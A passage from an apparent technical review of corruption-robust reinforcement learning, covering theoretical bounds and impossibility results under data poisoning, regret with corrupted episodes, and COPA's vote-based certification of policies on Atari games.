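The constant $\xi$ measures the amount of data in the least-covered direction and is at most $1/d$ in the setting of Zhang and colleagues. Much like $M$, $\kappa$ compares the coverage a policy needs with the coverage the data provide. Ye and colleagues scale rewards so that they total at most 1 per episode, while the other two groups allow about 1 per step.

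These bounds are also too loose to be informative for the locomotion tests. With 1,000 steps and 20 features, Zhang and colleagues' full-coverage bound falls below the largest possible return only if the attacker alters fewer than about one transition in 20 million. Ye and colleagues' corruption term is much smaller. With 1,000 episodes and 20 features, it stays below the maximum return until $\zeta$ reaches 50. But their bound for clean data, roughly $Hd^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$, would need about 8 billion episodes to become informative.

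Yang and colleagues point out that a bound based on $\zeta$, unlike one based on $c$, can still apply when every transition is slightly wrong.

### What no offline learner can achieve

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than about $dHc$ on every linear problem, even if the learner chooses which data to collect and the attacker changes only rewards.

The argument depends on how little data covers the rarest state–action pairs. Suppose a log covers 100 pairs equally and the attacker may alter 0.1% of it. By altering records for only one pair, the attacker can falsify a tenth of that pair's records and, with rewards of 0 or 1, shift its average by 0.1. If the log then shows an average of 0.60 for this action and 0.55 for another action in the same state, the first action's true average could be 0.60 or 0.50. Whichever action the learner chooses, it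 loses 0.05 per step in one of the two cases, and more data of the same kind can't show which case is true.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once the number of features $d$ reaches $1/c$, where $c$ is the corruption rate. At the standard rate of 30%, four features are enough. The experiments can still show good scores because their attackers choose transitions at random and limit the size of each change, so no part of the data has much more than 30% of its records corrupted.

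A second impossibility concerns learners that don't know the corruption rate. Suppose a log has 100 records of one action, all with a reward of 1, and 9,900 records of another with an average reward of 0.5. If the log is clean, the first action is better. If an attacker has altered 1% of the log, the first action's true average reward may be 0. A learner that finds the best action in every clean dataset must choose the first action, so it loses 0.5 if that action's true average reward is 0.

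The method of Zhang and colleagues needs $c$, or a close upper bound on it, when coverage is partial but not when it is full. An offline learner cannot check by trying the first action more often, as an online learner could.

An engineer with a log of unknown quality and poor coverage can't expect any algorithm to provide both full performance on clean data and protection against corruption. To choose defence settings, the engineer needs outside evidence about the corruption rate, such as a sensor's known failure rate.

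### Rare records and irrelevant features

The theoretical algorithm of Ye and colleagues gives less weight to rare transitions. The uncertainty of a transition is the amount by which two value functions can differ there while nearly agreeing on the rest of the data. In the linear case, it is roughly one over the square root of the number of similar transitions, so it is about 0.1 for a state-action pair recorded 100 times and 1 for a pair recorded once. As in UWMSG, once the uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, the weight of the transition's squared error falls in inverse proportion to the uncertainty. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the pair recorded once gets a tenth of the usual weight. Because the weights also affect the uncertainties, the algorithm recomputes both until the weights settle to within a factor of 2.

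This directly counters an attack on the rarest pair, but it cannot remove the damage entirely. Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows as $d\zeta/n$, so no method could do substantially better on linear problems of this kind. Choosing the right $\alpha$ requires knowing $\zeta$. In their experiments, they instead tuned $\alpha$ and measured uncertainty by how much neural networks disagreed, so the theorem does not cover UWMSG as tested.

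Tran and colleagues deal with irrelevant features. If only $s = 5$ of $d = 10{,}000$ features matter, replacing $\sqrt{d}$ with $\sqrt{s}$ in a bound makes it about 45 times smaller. It is hard to be pessimistic without knowing which five matter. A method that lowers the value of every state and action separately must allow for every small set of features that might matter, and the resulting penalties can outweigh the values themselves. Their learner first fixes a policy and then finds its lowest value at the starting state that is consistent with the data, so only that one value has to be pessimistic.

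The partial-coverage bound in the table requires a regression method that is too slow for large problems. With a faster method, the $\sqrt{c}$ in the bound becomes $c^{1/4}$, which is ten times larger when 0.01% of the trajectories are false. Even with the faster method, another step of the algorithm has no known efficient solution.

### Regret under corrupted episodes

Online bounds limit regret, the total reward lost during learning. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) considers an attacker who corrupts the decision process in some episodes, and Zhang and colleagues note that this includes both rewards and transitions. For problems small enough to list, one of its bounds has the form

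$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \text{regret without corruption} + m^2,$$

where $m$ is the total corruption, counted here in episodes, and other problem-dependent factors are left out.

Suppose an agent trains for a million episodes, each worth at most 1. With 100 corrupted episodes, the extra term is 10,000, or 1% of the possible reward. With 1,000, it is a million, which is all of the possible reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful only when the number of corrupted episodes is below about the square root of the total. A later method by Wei and Luo gives a guarantee whenever the corrupted share shrinks towards zero but, unlike the earlier bound, this guarantee does not get tighter when the best action is clearly better than the others.

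Ye and colleagues describe the ideal as a bound whose corruption term grows in proportion to the total corruption. Earlier work had shown that this is the slowest growth possible in simpler problems. A thousand corrupted episodes would then reduce the reward by about 1,000, or 0.1%. They had already achieved this linear growth online with the same kind of weights. But a constant corruption rate can still do harm under such a bound, since corrupting 30% of the episodes can remove about 30% of the reward.

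Some guarantees also depend on the order in which the attacker and the agent act. Some of the online guarantees that Ye and colleagues review assume that the attacker acts before the agent decides, so they would not cover Liu and Lai's attacker, who sees the chosen action and then replaces it.

### Counting the poisoned trajectories a policy can tolerate

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, certify a particular trained policy instead of bounding the loss of an algorithm in general. The method needs no coverage condition and no limit on how badly a trajectory is falsified. It applies to agents with a short list of possible actions:

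1. Assign each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups by a fixed rule that uses only its own contents.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. At every step, let the policies vote and take the most popular action.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one policy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different group. Each affected policy can move one vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the vote is 35 to 15, nine changes leave it at 26 to 24 at worst, so the action stays the same. Likewise, if the 35 to 15 vote came from a log already corrupted by nine such changes, the clean log would have produced the same action.

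The dataset for the Atari game Freeway held 121,892 trajectories, and the most secure decision tolerated changes to 0.02% of them, or about 24. For Breakout, it tolerated changes to 0.01% of 209,049. Both results match the limit set by the vote, since even a unanimous decision by 50 policies can tolerate at most 25 changes. More groups would raise this limit but leave less data for each policy.

An action can be stable and still be bad, so Wu and colleagues also certify a minimum total reward. Their search follows every action the attacker could make win at each step and reports the lowest total reward among the resulting episodes. An exact vote count rules out the actions that could not win, which keeps the search small. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, and the attacker can change five votes. The last action could reach six votes, but to win with six it would need both rivals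 to fall to five, which takes nine changes. The search assumes a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, and it covered 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout.

The protection can reduce performance on clean data. On Breakout, 50 policies voting step by step scored 60 on average. One policy trained on all the data scored 98, though with a spread of 117. Pooling votes over the last four steps makes decisions more stable in Freeway, where moving forward is nearly always right. In Breakout, where the paddle must often change direction, pooling cut the score to 15.

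Voting does not carry over to the locomotion robots, because two policies almost never choose exactly the same torque. Taking the median torque would limit how much a few poisoned policies could change the command, but guaranteeing a minimum return would also require a proof of how the robot responds to the remaining error.
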